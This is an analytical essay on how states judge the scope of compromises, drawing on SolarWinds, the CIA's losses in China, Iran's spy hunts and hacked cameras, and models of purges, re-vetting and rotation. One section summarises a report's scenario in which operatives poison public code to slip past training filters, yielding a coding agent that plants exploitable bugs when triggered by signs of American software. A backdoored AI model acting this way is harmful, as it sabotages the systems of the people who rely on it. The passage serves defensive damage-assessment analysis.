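The SolarWinds hack shows how much such records can narrow the estimated scope of a compromise. SolarWinds is a Texas company that makes Orion, software organisations use to manage their computer networks. Hackers whom the US government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence broke into the company and planted a program on the computers that assembled Orion. The program inserted malicious code into updates before SolarWinds signed them, so the updates customers received in spring 2020 carried a genuine signature. Nobody noticed until December, when the security firm FireEye investigated a break-in on its own network.

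SolarWinds knew which versions contained the code and estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed one of them. The hackers went on to exploit far fewer. In February 2021 the White House put the number at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

Investigators could separate the two groups by how the hackers had responded to the code. After lying dormant for up to two weeks, the code looked up an internet address that contained a scrambled version of the victim's network name. The hackers let most of these lookups lead nowhere, but for victims that interested them, the reply directed the code to a second server, from which they could send it commands. An organisation that had kept its records of address lookups could check whether it had ever received that reply.

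An organisation without those logs knew that the code had been on its network for months, but it could not rule out further activity, because that activity would not have been recorded. The US Government Accountability Office later reported that federal agencies had preserved data to different standards, which limited the evidence investigators could collect. Without logs, a cautious organisation has to assume that the intruders reached everything the infected machine could reach.

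The list of 18,000 also missed some victims. In January 2021 the acting head of the US cybersecurity agency said that about 30 percent of the known victims of the wider campaign had no direct connection to SolarWinds. The hackers had reached them in other ways, such as by guessing passwords. A version registry records who received the tainted file, which isn't quite the same as whose systems the attacker got into.

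Logs are also no use if the intruder can edit them. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne recommend that AI developers keep tamper-proof logs.

### One altered model, many units and everything they produced

A registry can quickly identify every drone that runs the altered weights, but tracing what those drones produced takes longer. Suppose their model also reported which vehicles it saw, and left out trucks with the enemy's painted marker. Those reports may have gone into maps, estimates of enemy strength and the training data for the next model. Replacing the weights corrects none of these, and the next model may learn to overlook the same trucks.

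Banerjee and Aarne's report describes an extreme version of this problem. In its scenario, set in late 2028, Chinese operatives steal the credentials of several engineers at a leading AI company and study how it filters its training data. They then fill public code repositories with poisoned material that will get past the filters. The coding agent trained on this material writes exploitable bugs only when it sees signs that it is working on American software. The developer discovers this nine months after releasing the agent, and the United States has to treat every system updated in that time as compromised.

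Good records would help less here than they did with SolarWinds. A record of which code the agent wrote wouldn't narrow the search much, because in the scenario AI writes about 95 percent of new code at the top American technology companies. Knowing the trigger wouldn't narrow it much either if the trigger is a comment style common among American programmers. The bugs look like ordinary mistakes and are no more frequent than in other AI-written code, so finding one doesn't show that anyone planted it. The starting date of the compromise is also uncertain, because the operatives were inside the company before it trained this agent and might have interfered with other models too.

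The scenario may still exaggerate how much repair is needed. A bank doesn't need to know whether a flaw in its login system is sabotage or an honest error, since it has to fix the flaw either way. Reviewers could begin with the code that guards payments, weapons and power stations, and leave the rest for later. This would be slow and expensive, and they would miss some bugs, but it is a smaller job than rewriting everything.

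### Was it a person or a machine?

In all these examples the state knows what kind of compromise it has. In other cases a state often knows only that secrets are getting out. Between 2010 and 2012 Chinese counterintelligence dismantled the CIA's network of sources in China. Early reports said that China had killed or imprisoned up to 20 sources, and later estimates put the loss at 30 or more. American officials compared the damage to what Ames and Hanssen had done.

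The investigators disagreed about the cause. Some suspected a mole and came to focus on Jerry Chun Shing Lee, who had left the CIA in 2007. The FBI arrested him in January 2018, and in 2019 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to give defence information to China. His conviction did not publicly establish whether he had betrayed the network.

Other investigators blamed the online system the CIA used to communicate with its sources. *Foreign Policy* reported in 2018 that the agency had brought the system from its operations in the Middle East and wrongly believed that China couldn't break into it. According to Yahoo News, the system consisted of ordinary-looking websites, some of which could be found with a carefully worded Google search. In 2022 Reuters reported that there had been more than 350 of these sites, in languages that suggested the CIA had used them in at least 20 countries.

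The two explanations imply compromises of very different scope. A mole could betray only the sources he knew about or could look up, while a broken communications system exposed everyone who used it, possibly on several continents, including sources whom no single officer knew. If the CIA had blamed only Lee and kept the websites running, it could have gone on losing people. A real mole could have betrayed the replacement system if the agency had shut down the websites and stopped looking for him.

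Investigators can tell the causes apart by comparing the actual losses with those each cause would produce. Losing a source whom the suspect couldn't have known about counts against the mole theory, and losing one who never used the websites counts against the technical theory. Investigators can also check whether losses continue after the suspect loses access or the service switches the system off. In the Ames case, a similar comparison showed that Howard's betrayal couldn't account for all the losses.

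This method works badly when both causes are real, because each can account for some of the evidence for the other. The enemy can also confuse the comparison by waiting, or by arresting only sources whose loss fits the wrong theory. The CIA needed years to rebuild, and in 2023 its director, William Burns, said only that it had made progress.

### Iran's hunt for spies after June 2025

Iran seems to have had both problems at once. During the 12-day war of June 2025, Israel killed nuclear scientists and several top commanders of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that protects Iran's ruling system. Iranian officials spoke of an unprecedented infiltration of their security services, according to the BBC's *Iran carries out wave of arrests and executions*. Fars, a news agency linked to the IRGC, reported more than 700 arrests in 12 days. During the war, Iran executed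 three people accused of spying for Israel, and it executed three more the day after the ceasefire. State television broadcast alleged confessions, though human rights groups point out that Iran has long extracted confessions by force.

The 700 arrests do not measure how many officers Israel had recruited. The New Arab's *Spies and scapegoats* (2025) describes the detainees as including government employees, activists, and foreign or dual nationals. A journalist told the outlet that most of the dozens arrested in the city of Qom were Afghans or other foreigners. The rights group Justice for Iran documented cases of people arrested merely for being near a place that Israel had bombed. State-linked media also urged the public to report anyone behaving suspiciously, including people in masks, hats or sunglasses, which produces many names but very little information about the Ministry of Defence.

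The evidence about turned officials is much thinner. An unnamed official in the president's administration told The New Arab that Russia had alerted Iran to a senior Defence Ministry figure suspected of working for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and that Iran had quickly arrested and executed him. If this is true, Iran learned about him from a foreign ally, not from the mass arrests, and killed the man who could have revealed the most about how far the infiltration went. By September 2025, Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in London and critical of the government, could point to only one major counterintelligence result, the execution of a nuclear scientist accused of betraying colleagues whom Israel later killed.

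The UN's special rapporteur on human rights in Iran said that month that the country had executed 11 people for espionage in 2025, at least nine of them after Israel attacked on 13 June, Iran International reported. Rights groups consider the courts that convicted them unfair, and the count doesn't show how many of the dead were spies or how many were officers.

In November 2025 unnamed Iranian officials told *The Telegraph* how the hunt was affecting the security services. Iran International's summary of the article, *Iran's top brass grappling with distrust after June war* (2025), reports that members of the IRGC and other agencies had come to distrust one another and were trying hard to prove their loyalty. Another summary, Israel Hayom's *Peak paranoia*, adds that old disputes between agencies had turned into accusations made for revenge. Some officials also feared that Israeli agents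 inside the services were denouncing loyal colleagues to get rid of them.

None of the officials gave a confirmed example, so their claims are evidence of a fear, not of an Israeli operation. But the fear alone makes it harder to establish how far the compromise reaches. An accusation might come from an honest colleague, a rival or a spy, and investigators who can't tell which have little reason to believe it. Displays of loyalty don't help either. Iran International reported that one IRGC commander publicly warned Iranians to be suspicious of people who chant radical slogans, because infiltrators may pose as the truest believers.

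### Tehran's cameras

While Iran was hunting for people, Israel was reportedly watching through Iran's own cameras. Tehran has tens of thousands of street cameras, many installed in response to protests, and the authorities use cameras in the subway to identify women who don't wear the compulsory headscarf. Israel copied the footage without needing to disable or control the cameras, so they kept working for Iran's police, who would have noticed nothing wrong.

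On 28 February 2026, the first day of a joint American and Israeli war on Iran, an Israeli air strike killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at his compound in Tehran. The *Financial Times*, citing two unnamed people, reported that Israel had hacked nearly all of the city's traffic cameras years earlier and had been sending the pictures to servers in Israel (the article also appeared in The Irish Times as *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution*, 2026). One camera showed where the bodyguards of senior officials parked their own cars. Algorithms helped to build files on the guards' addresses, working hours and routes, and on whom each guard usually protected.

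The Associated Press cited two unnamed sources of its own, an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation, in *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent. Israel hacked it* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Only the person briefed on the operation said that almost all the traffic cameras had been hacked. The two news organisations may have spoken to some of the same people, so the claim isn't necessarily twice as well supported. Neither the Israeli prime minister's office nor the CIA commented.

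Iranian politicians had publicly said much the same beforehand. An exile group leaked footage from Tehran's Evin prison in 2021, and in 2022 another group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city. During the June 2025 war Israel used cameras to find and bomb a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, according to Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary. Iran had discovered the compromise at least five months before Khamenei's death. In September 2025 Mahmoud Nabavian, the deputy chairman of parliament's national security committee, told Iranian media that "all the cameras at our intersections are in the hands of Israel."

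An unnamed regional official told the *Financial Times* that Iran then installed more cameras to monitor protesters in December 2025, and that Israel hacked them in real time. The official said the pictures helped Israel identify members of the Basij, the paramilitary force that Iran uses against protesters. The article also ran in The Irish Times as *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026).

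If so, the problem probably wasn't confined to the old cameras. Matt Brown, a security researcher interviewed for Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*, suspects that Tehran's cameras were on a private network closed to the internet. He said such networks are hard to get into, but the cameras on them often don't require passwords because their designers assume no intruder will get that far. An intruder already inside could have reached each new camera as Iran plugged it in. Brown was describing how such systems usually work and had not inspected Tehran's.

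### The human source

Khamenei's killing may not have depended on the cameras. They were one of hundreds of intelligence streams and were used alongside hacked mobile phone networks. According to The Irish Times, both people who described the hacking also said that the CIA had a human source, who provided more concrete information about the meeting that Saturday morning. *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* account in which the United States and Israel had both intended to strike on Friday night, but their leaders decided to open the war on Saturday morning instead after the CIA learned of the meeting and told the Israelis. The quoted passage doesn't explain how the CIA found out.

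Iranian investigators therefore face a version of the CIA's problem in China. They have to both find the source and replace the cameras, because a source left in place can still report the next meeting and the existing cameras still show where the next leader's guards park. The two breaches may be connected, since a single insider can let an enemy into a closed camera network.

The published accounts are also a poor guide for those investigators, because they come from people with an interest in what Iran believes. An official could credit cameras to protect a spy, or invent a spy to turn Iranian officers against each other.

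### What Iran has done since

Iran has continued to arrest and execute people it accuses of spying. In March 2026 it announced the arrest of 97 people whom it called soldiers of Israel (Fox News, *Iran arrests 97 people it accuses of being 'soldiers of Israel'*, 2026). By September it had made thousands of arrests and carried out dozens of executions since the start of the war, according to ABC Color's *Irán ejecuta a un hombre condenado por supuesto espionaje* (2026). NewsX's *He Contacted CIA First, Then Mossad* cites a much lower minimum from human rights groups, at least a dozen executions for espionage since June 2025. One of those executed was a former employee of Iran's atomic energy organisation. The courts release so little evidence that outsiders can't tell how many of the condemned had spied, or how many had ever served in the security forces.

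Some signs point to a more selective approach. The official who spoke to The New Arab in 2025 said the government had begun to vet leadership circles and examine security officers' family and social ties. But the biggest change at the top came from Israeli and American strikes, which killed many of the commanders. In August 2026 the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, put Hossein Taeb in charge of the Basij and told him to build a "popular intelligence network", according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026). Taeb had run the IRGC's intelligence organisation until Ali Khamenei dismissed him in 2022, after a failed operation in Turkey and a series of Israeli assassinations that he hadn't prevented. Iranian state media took his new task to mean wider monitoring of the population, which is likely to produce more civilian suspects.

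Less is known about the cameras. A limited news search found no report that Iran had taken them offline, replaced them or checked them for intruders. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) notes that the government cut off the internet across the country about four hours into the February attack. That could have interrupted some of the feeds, but Iran also cuts off the internet during protests, so the shutdown was not necessarily a response to hacking. It may not have ended Israel's access to cameras either, since according to The Irish Times, Israel was still using traffic cameras, dashboard cameras and drones to identify Basij checkpoints in March.

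Russia's reaction is better documented. Alexander Bortnikov, the head of the FSB, said publicly in May 2026 that backdoors in the software of Tehran's video surveillance had helped to locate the Iranian officials who died. Two unnamed people told the *Financial Times* that Russia had shut down parts of the separate camera system that protects Vladimir Putin. One of them said it came back on only after engineers had searched it and tried to isolate it from the internet. Moscow also has nearly 300,000 ordinary cameras. An independent Ukrainian hacker told the newspaper that cameras in the city, even around the Kremlin, were still working and still "regularly hacked".

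## Do purges, re-vetting and rotation remove the disloyal?

A state that can't tell which of its officers the enemy has turned may remove everyone it doubts. Whether this makes the service more loyal depends on how well the state's test identifies disloyal officers and on who replaces those removed.

Suppose 1 percent of a service's 10,000 officers have been turned. The state tests every officer and dismisses those flagged by the test, which catches 80 percent of the turned officers and wrongly flags 10 percent of the loyal ones. It dismisses 80 turned officers and 990 loyal ones, and 20 turned officers stay. It then hires 1,070 replacements. If 1 percent of these are also turned, that adds about 11, so the service has about 31 turned officers after the purge.

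The general formula is

b′ = b × (1 − s) + r × [s × b + f × (1 − b)],

where b, s and f mean the same as in the polygraph formula, b′ is the share of turned officers after the purge, and r is the share of replacements who are turned. The first term counts the turned officers the test missed, and the second counts those who arrive with the replacements.

| Case | Turned officers missed | Turned replacements | Turned officers afterwards |
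|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20 | 11 | 31 |
| Test catches only 40% of turned officers | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Test wrongly flags 20% of loyal officers | 20 | 21 | 41 |
| 10% of replacements are turned | 20 | 107 | 127 |

In the last case, the purge raises the number of turned officers from 100 to 127, because the replacements are more likely to be turned than the people they replace. Of the 1,070 officers dismissed, 80 were turned, or about 7.5 percent, so the purge helps only if fewer than 7.5 percent of the replacements are turned. An enemy who hears that a thousand posts are about to open has a strong reason to raise the share of replacements who are turned. The state can also screen applicants with the same test, which would leave about 22 turned officers instead of 31 if 1 percent of applicants are turned.

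Repeating the purge helps less each time. If the test's errors were independent, a second round would leave about 16 turned officers, and further rounds would never bring the total below about 13, though each would remove roughly 1,000 loyal officers. In practice the errors are probably not independent, since a spy who beat the test once may well beat it again in the same way.

### Why frightened officers all look loyal

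The sum treats officers as if they sat still while the state tested them. In reality they know that a purge is coming, and they change what they do. Montagnes and Wolton (2019), in *Mass Purges*, built a formal model of this. A ruler faces a large number of subordinates, some loyal and some not, and only the subordinate knows which he is. The disloyal could be saboteurs, opponents or people who joined for the privileges. The game has four steps:

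1. The ruler decides how violent the purge will be, anywhere from a fine to deportation or death.
2. Each subordinate decides how hard to work on a task of his own. The harder he works, the likelier he is to succeed.
3. The ruler sees who succeeded and who failed, but not how hard anyone tried. She chooses what share of each group to purge, and purging more people costs her more.
4. Replacements arrive, and everyone works for one more round with no purge at the end.

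If the ruler purges only people who failed, a subordinate's effort is

e = v + k × (V + L),

where v is what he gains from success itself, k is the share of failures the ruler purges, V is the value to him of still having his job in the second round, and L is the harm he suffers if purged. Loyal subordinates care more about the work, so their v and V are higher. They try harder and fail less often, which makes failure a sign of disloyalty, though an unreliable one.

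More violence raises L, so everyone works harder. Its effect on selection, the share of loyal people after the purge, depends on how violent the purge already was. At low levels of violence, the ruler spares some of those who fail because purging takes resources. As the threat grows, a growing share of those who fail are disloyal, so she gains from purging more of them. Selection improves until she is purging everyone who fails. Beyond that point, more violence mostly leads the disloyal to work hard enough to succeed and escape the purge.

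As a hypothetical example of what happens at that point, suppose 300 officers are loyal and 600 are disloyal, the ruler purges everyone who fails, and a third of the replacements are loyal. Under a mild threat, 50% of the loyal officers and 20% of the disloyal ones succeed. A severe threat raises both rates by 40 percentage points, to 90% and 60%.

| | Mild threat | Severe threat |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal officers who succeed | 150 | 270 |
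| Disloyal officers who succeed | 120 | 360 |
| Officers purged | 630 | 270 |
| Loyal replacements | 210 | 90 |
| Loyal officers afterwards | 360 | 360 |

The severe threat more than doubles the number of completed tasks but leaves the service exactly as disloyal as the mild one does. If half of the replacements were loyal, the service would end up with 405 loyal officers under the severe threat and 465 under the mild one, because the purge would make room for fewer loyal recruits under the severe threat.

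A ruler who has plenty of good replacements and can purge easily may then purge even the officials who succeeded. Stalin seems to have understood that success did not prove loyalty, remarking that "saboteurs disguise themselves by over-fulfilling the plan." Montagnes and Wolton think the Great Terror of 1936 to 1938 may have helped to get more work out of Soviet officials, but that so violent a purge was badly suited to removing a fifth column, the purpose Stalin's lieutenants later gave for it.

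The model fits enemy recruitment only in part. The condition about replacements, the same one as in the worked sum, still applies. The link between loyalty and performance is much less reliable. A recruited officer has good reason to excel, because promotion gives him access to better secrets, and his handlers can help by feeding him minor successes. If turned officers perform as well as loyal ones, failure is no evidence of disloyalty, and if they perform better, a ruler who purges those who fail removes the wrong people. The model also fixes each person's loyalty at the start, whereas an enemy can recruit an officer the week after he survives a purge.

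### Killing innocents on purpose

Stalin's purges also killed enormous numbers of people who were no threat to him. In *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2006) asked whether it could be rational for a dictator who wants only to stay in power to do this knowingly. Their model concerns ordinary citizens, so it does not include replacements for the people killed.

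A share α of the population are enemies of the ruler, who can overthrow him if their share exceeds a threshold θ. His secret police label each person an enemy or harmless, and are right with probability ρ. Among the people they label enemies, a share q really are. The polygraph formula gives q, with α as the base rate, ρ in place of s and 1 − ρ in place of f.

To bring the share of enemies down to the threshold, the dictator has to eliminate a share of the population equal to

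m = (α − θ) / (q − θ).

Suppose 100 people in every 1,000 are enemies and the dictator is safe as long as enemies make up no more than 8 percent of the population. With perfect information he would kill 22 people, all of them enemies. If the police are right 80 percent of the time, he has to kill 88, of whom 61 are innocent. At 70 percent he kills 159 people, of whom 126 are innocent, and the total killed is higher than the number of enemies. In both cases he knows in advance that most of the people he kills will be innocent, and he goes ahead because he doesn't mind.

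Stalin said something very close to this when he told the party that the goal would be achieved even if only 5 percent of those killed were truly enemies. The archives Gregory and colleagues used also suggest that his police grew less discriminating over time. They executed or imprisoned about a third of the people they arrested in 1930, and 85 percent in 1937. In an operation against Germans in the Perm region, they arrested 4,142 people, of whom only 390 were German.

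This is consistent with the model but doesn't prove it. There were only three campaigns to compare, and in practice Stalin decided who counted as an enemy. He also didn't set the number of executions alone. The main campaign of 1937 began with a limit of about 76,000 executions and ended with about 387,000, after regional police chiefs had lobbied for higher limits.

The threshold doesn't carry over to a state worried about foreign recruitment. A rebellion needs many people, so a dictator can live with some enemies. But a single turned officer with access to the war plans may be enough to lose a battle, so the tolerable number is close to zero. A purge of this kind can't reduce the number that far. With police who are right 80 percent of the time, killing all 260 people they label as enemies in every 1,000 would still leave 20 enemies among the 740 survivors.

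### When a purge favours the people it is meant to catch

*Can Mass Purges Root out Corruption?* (Wolton, Wang and Lützenrath, 2025) models an anti-corruption campaign in which officials may be honest or corrupt, and loyal or disloyal. In the model, the purge always increases the proportion of corrupt officials if the ruler can detect embezzlement so easily that nobody dares to embezzle during the campaign.

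This could plausibly happen once everyone has stopped stealing, because the ruler then has to judge officials by something other than theft, such as their work. Corrupt officials have the most to gain from keeping their jobs, since they can start stealing again later, so they may work the hardest.

A turned officer can also stop meeting his handlers during a spy hunt and work hard until it ends, so the hunt tends to leave patient spies in place. The comparison has limits, because a spy leaves old evidence behind, as Ames did in his bank records, and perhaps an embezzler does too. The result therefore applies most clearly to a campaign that looks only at current behavior.

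China shows how hard it is to judge such a campaign from the outside. *Xi's Forever Purge* (Thomas and Wang, 2026) reports that the Communist Party's discipline authorities filed more than a million cases in 2025, almost seven times as many as in the year Xi Jinping took office, and that Xi removed two of his top generals in January 2026. The China Research Center (2025) took an earlier round of detentions and an apparent second big purge of the army as signs that Xi was not close to rooting out corruption. That may be right, but cases would also rise if the investigators were getting better, or if Xi were using corruption charges to remove people for other reasons.

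### Deterrence and its opposite

A purge that caught nobody might still be worthwhile if it frightened officers into refusing the enemy's offers, as the prospect of a polygraph might have deterred Ames.

What deters an officer is the difference between what happens to him if he is guilty and what happens if he is innocent. With s and f as in the purge formula, and a punishment that costs him L, accepting the enemy's offer adds

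(s − f) × L

to his expected punishment. With the test in the worked sum, the difference in risk is 70 percentage points. If the state relaxes its standards of proof until it also condemns half of the loyal officers, the difference drops to 30 points, and it would need punishments more than twice as harsh to deter anyone as strongly. If it arrests people at random, the difference is zero. Officers are then terrified but have no reason to stay loyal, since loyalty doesn't protect them.

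Wiping a drone, by contrast, removes whatever was on it but doesn't affect how other drones behave. To deter tampering, a state has to deter the people who might do it, for example by imprisoning a bribed engineer.

Fear can also make officers hide things from the state. The best statistical evidence comes from Mao's China. In 1957 the Communist Party purged people it called rightists, including many local officials, often for criticising its farm policies. Mao then demanded huge increases in the harvest during the Great Leap Forward. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) compared about 1,400 counties and found that officials in counties with more purge victims were more likely to announce implausibly high crop yields in the party's newspaper. Officials in these counties also took more grain from farmers, and more people died there in the famine.

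The effects are modest but not trivial. Officials in a county with 226 purge victims were 11 percentage points more likely to leave farmers with less than a subsistence ration than officials in a county with 55. The predicted death rate in a famine year was also higher, at 28 per thousand compared with 26.

The purge may have hit hardest in places that were already different. To check this, He and Wu compared counties on either side of a front line from the civil war of the 1940s, which had moved as battles were won and lost. The Communists had taken control later on the southern side, where both the purge and the famine were harsher. The result is persuasive if the two sides did not otherwise differ in ways that affected the famine.

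They also found very few signs that the purge had changed who was in charge. Counties with more victims did not replace their party secretaries more often, and officials had often picked victims just to fill quotas. The data couldn't precisely separate the effect of fear from the effect of replacing officials, but fear seems to have mattered more. This is a problem for a ruler hunting for spies, because officers who are afraid to report a bad harvest will probably also be afraid to report a breach in their own unit.

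Other officers defect to escape a purge. Genrikh Lyushkov commanded Stalin's secret police in the Soviet Far East and had carried out purges there. In June 1938, expecting to be next, he crossed the border to the Japanese and told them what he knew about Soviet forces in the region. He might never have defected without the purge. The CIA's abrupt dismissal of Edward Lee Howard had a similar result on a smaller scale.

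### Re-vetting the Afghan forces

Re-vetting is a milder remedy, since the state is supposed to examine each person before removing him. Afghanistan tried it in 2012, when men in Afghan uniform were killing the NATO troops who trained and fought beside them. By September, these "green-on-blue" attacks had caused one in seven NATO deaths that year, according to RAND's *Afghan Training Violence* (2012).

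Afghanistan already had an eight-step vetting process for recruits, including references from tribal elders, community guarantees and biometric checks. But the US military said the Afghans weren't following it, according to WGBH's *U.S., Afghan Forces Try To Rebuild Trust* (2012). No one questioned soldiers returning from leave either, though extremists had a chance to influence them while they were away. The authorities tightened the process during 2012, and CSIS's *Afghanistan* lists other new measures, such as more counterintelligence teams, interviews after leave and an anonymous reporting system.

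In September the Afghans set out to recheck every soldier, commando and policeman, which meant "digging through mountains of personnel records" (Bowman, *Afghan Troops Vetted Again After U.S., NATO Attacks*, 2012). An American general said that 200 to 300 troops had so far come under suspicion and lost their jobs (*Hundreds Fired as Afghans Re-Screen Force*, 2012). The Afghan defence ministry's spokesman said that hundreds had been sacked or detained, and that the ministry had evidence against some of them, but "in others we were simply suspicious" (International Business Times, *Green-On-Blue Attacks Prompt Afghan Army to Sack, Arrest Hundreds of Soldiers*).

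Three hundred people were less than 0.1 percent of a force of about 327,000, though the rechecking had only just begun. *Afghan Insider Attacks Force Suspension of Recruit Training*, an article in the partisan magazine The New American, reports that the authorities removed five of about 1,100 Afghan Local Police members who had been rechecked. It isn't clear how many of the five, or of the other 1,095 or so, were working for the Taliban.

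The table shows what happened to the attacks, using figures that *Dress Like Allies, Kill Like Enemies* (Ahmad 2017) compiled from public sources. The last column is calculated from those figures.

| Year | Attacks | Coalition dead | Coalition troops | Attacks per 10,000 troops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 16 | 35 | 130,313 | 1.2 |
| 2012 | 44 | 62 | 102,508 | 4.3 |
| 2013 | 13 | 14 | 84,271 | 1.5 |
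| 2014 | 7 | 4 | 28,360 | 2.5 |
| 2015 | 5 | 8 | 12,905 | 3.9 |
| 2016 | 3 | 2 | 13,332 | 2.3 |

Attacks fell by 70 percent between 2012 and 2013, while the number of coalition troops fell by only 18 percent, so the withdrawal can't explain most of that drop. After 2013, attacks declined mainly because there were fewer coalition troops to target. Relative to the number of troops, attacks became more common, although the 2015 rate is based on only five attacks, and the troops who stayed were largely trainers and advisers, who worked closely with Afghans.

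Re-vetting may explain some of the fall in attacks in 2013, but a lot else changed at the same time. The Washington Times (2012) describes "guardian angels", armed soldiers who watched over their comrades during meetings with Afghans, as well as safe zones on Afghan bases and training in how to respond to a gunman. The US also paused some of its training of Afghan recruits. These measures would have reduced the attacks even if every disloyal Afghan had kept his job. And 2012 was an extraordinarily bad year, so 2013 was likely to be better anyway.

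The motives for the attacks also suggest that re-vetting could have prevented only some of them. Ahmad attributes at least 25 percent of the attacks to Taliban infiltration, influence or impersonation and 14 percent to co-option, in which the Taliban won over or coerced men already serving. More than 40 percent came from personal grievances, such as a perceived insult or anger over a night raid. Screening for links to the Taliban won't identify a loyal soldier who later turns violent over a grievance, or an impostor who bought his uniform in a market and was never on the payroll.

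Even attackers with links were extremely rare. If a different serving member of the Afghan forces carried out each of the 44 attacks in 2012, about one member in 7,400 was an attacker. The test from the worked example would catch 35 of the 44 and wrongly flag some 32,700 others. The Afghans could have narrowed the search if the attackers had shared some feature, but *US, Afghan officials struggling to identify insider attack patterns* reported that the American general in charge of the analysis said he couldn't yet see any one pattern.

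The Taliban adapted too. Ahmad writes that as vetting made it harder to place their own men in the ranks, they recruited soldiers and policemen who had already passed, using money, religious appeals, tribal ties and threats, including the kidnapping of relatives. Tighter vetting lowered r in the formula, the share of recruits who were turned, but a single round of re-vetting can't catch people who are turned afterwards. The interviews after leave probably suited the problem better, because the authorities could repeat them each time a soldier returned.

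### Moving officers around

Rotation doesn't require the state to know who is disloyal, because it moves everybody.

In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004), Klaus Abbink used a laboratory experiment to test whether rotating officials reduces bribery. The German government had introduced rotation for its own staff as a precaution against corruption. One player could offer a bribe to another playing an official, who could accept it and then make a decision that favoured the briber at other people's expense. The official did not have to return the favour, and there was a small chance that both would be caught and lose their earnings. Some players kept the same partner throughout, while others changed partners every round. Changing partners significantly reduced both the bribes and the harmful decisions.

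Rotation probably reduces bribery because an illegal bargain depends on trust. The briber can't sue an official who pockets the money and does nothing, so he needs to deal with the same person again and again. Rotation should therefore work against a smuggler who pays a particular border guard. It is much less promising against a foreign intelligence service, which has recruited the officer himself, so his handlers can find him in his new job.

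Rulers also use rotation to put people they trust where trust matters most. In *The Strategic Shuffle* (2017), Mai Hassan analysed about 8,000 appointments of local security officers in Kenya in the 1990s, when the president faced elections. The president sent officers from his own ethnic group to areas where the vote was close, and kept officers from the opposition's groups away from those areas. He used ethnicity as a rough guide to loyalty, so he didn't have to find out which individuals were disloyal. This guide will mislead a ruler whenever the enemy recruits from the favoured group, which an intelligent enemy would try to do. Hassan's study is about loyalty to a president, so it can't show whether rotation stops foreign recruitment.

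Josef Woldense's *The Ruler's Game of Musical Chairs* (2018) traces how Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia moved his officials from post to post. The usual explanation is that rotation stops officials from staying in one place long enough to build a following and threaten the ruler.

Rotation also stops people from learning their jobs. A police chief who has spent ten years in a district knows which families are feuding, which informants lie and who doesn't belong there. His successor needs months or years to learn this, and may never manage it if the state moves him after two years. The state rotates chiefs to break these local ties, but a chief would also rely on them to hear that someone was recruiting among his men.

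Rotation can even help a spy who is already in place, since each new post gives him new secrets and new colleagues to betray. Ames kept working for the KGB while he was posted to Rome.

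## What do purges cost in capability?

A purge can weaken a force in four ways. The force loses skilled people. Their posts stay empty or go to people who aren't ready for them. The survivors stop acting on their own judgement, because a mistake might look like sabotage. People who had learned to work together no longer can, because some have gone or because they suspect each other. A state can count its lost officers and empty posts, but it may not notice the loss of initiative and trust until it has to fight.

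These measures leave out what happens to the victims. *The Anatomy of the Great Terror* (Zakharov and Sonin, 2025) cites an estimate that Stalin's Great Terror killed as many as 950,000 to 1.2 million people in 1937 and 1938. The secret police (NKVD) tortured army officers until they confessed and named others. A panel of three judges heard most cases against colonels and more senior officers. It gave each case 10 or 15 minutes, allowed no lawyer and always convicted. Those it condemned to death usually died the same day.

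### Half the generals, but not half the officers

On 11 June 1937 a closed military court condemned Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the Red Army's best-known strategist, and seven other senior officers on a false charge of plotting with Nazi Germany to overthrow the government. Whitewood (2012) argues in *The Red Army and the Terror* that Stalin nonetheless believed foreign agents had infiltrated the army, after the political police had exaggerated the threats to it for two decades. Stalin and his defence minister, Kliment Voroshilov, called on all ranks to denounce hidden enemies. Soldiers and officers sent in thousands of letters, and in the nine days after the trial the police arrested 980 senior officers.

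Zakharov and Sonin traced 1,844 men who held the rank of general or its equivalent just before the purge. The state executed at least 780 of them. Another 28 died before trial, two killed themselves during arrest, and up to 161 went to prison camps, where at least 68 died. The police arrested another 117 but later released them. The fate of 127 men is unknown. In total, the purge killed or imprisoned slightly more than half of the generals. Among corps commanders and above, it killed or imprisoned about 87 percent of those whose fate is known.

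Archival work suggests that the purge removed a much smaller share of the Red Army's officers than Western historians once believed. Whitewood, using counts by the historian Roger Reese, reports that the armed forces discharged 34,301 leaders between 1937 and May 1940 and eventually reinstated 11,596 of them, which leaves 22,705 who never came back. Reese put the officer corps at about 144,000 in 1937, so the permanent losses were about 16 percent of that total. They were a smaller share of the later corps, which grew quickly because the army recruited officers faster than it discharged them. The older estimate of about half relied on Voroshilov's announcement in November 1938 that the purge had removed more than 40,000 people, and on the assumption that the army had only about 80,000 officers.

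The two figures differ so much because the purge fell hardest on senior officers. In the Pacific Fleet, the police arrested 29 of the 34 officers ranked captain first rank or above, but only 99 of the 879 captain-lieutenants, a much more junior grade. Losses also varied by place. In the military district covering the south Caucasus, each of the seven divisions lost between 14 and 26.5 percent of its officers.

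The lower total makes it harder to blame the purge for the shortage of junior officers. The Red Army more than tripled in size between 1937 and 1941, so it would have been short of trained lieutenants and captains even if Stalin had arrested nobody. It could train a new lieutenant in a year or two, but it had no quick way to replace experienced corps commanders, most of whom it had lost in the purge.

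### Were the purged generals the ablest?

Zakharov and Sonin argue that the half of the generals who were lost were more likely to be the best than the worst, which would make the purge more harmful. They collected each general's age, rank, ethnicity, class background and service record from biographies and archives. They used regression, a statistical method that compares people who are alike in most recorded ways, to estimate how each characteristic changed the risk of execution, imprisonment or death in custody.

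Young generals were in much more danger than old ones. Among men of the same rank, being ten years older lowered the risk by about 14 to 17 percentage points. With other factors at their averages, a 40-year-old had a 66 percent chance of becoming a victim, compared with 38 percent for a 60-year-old.

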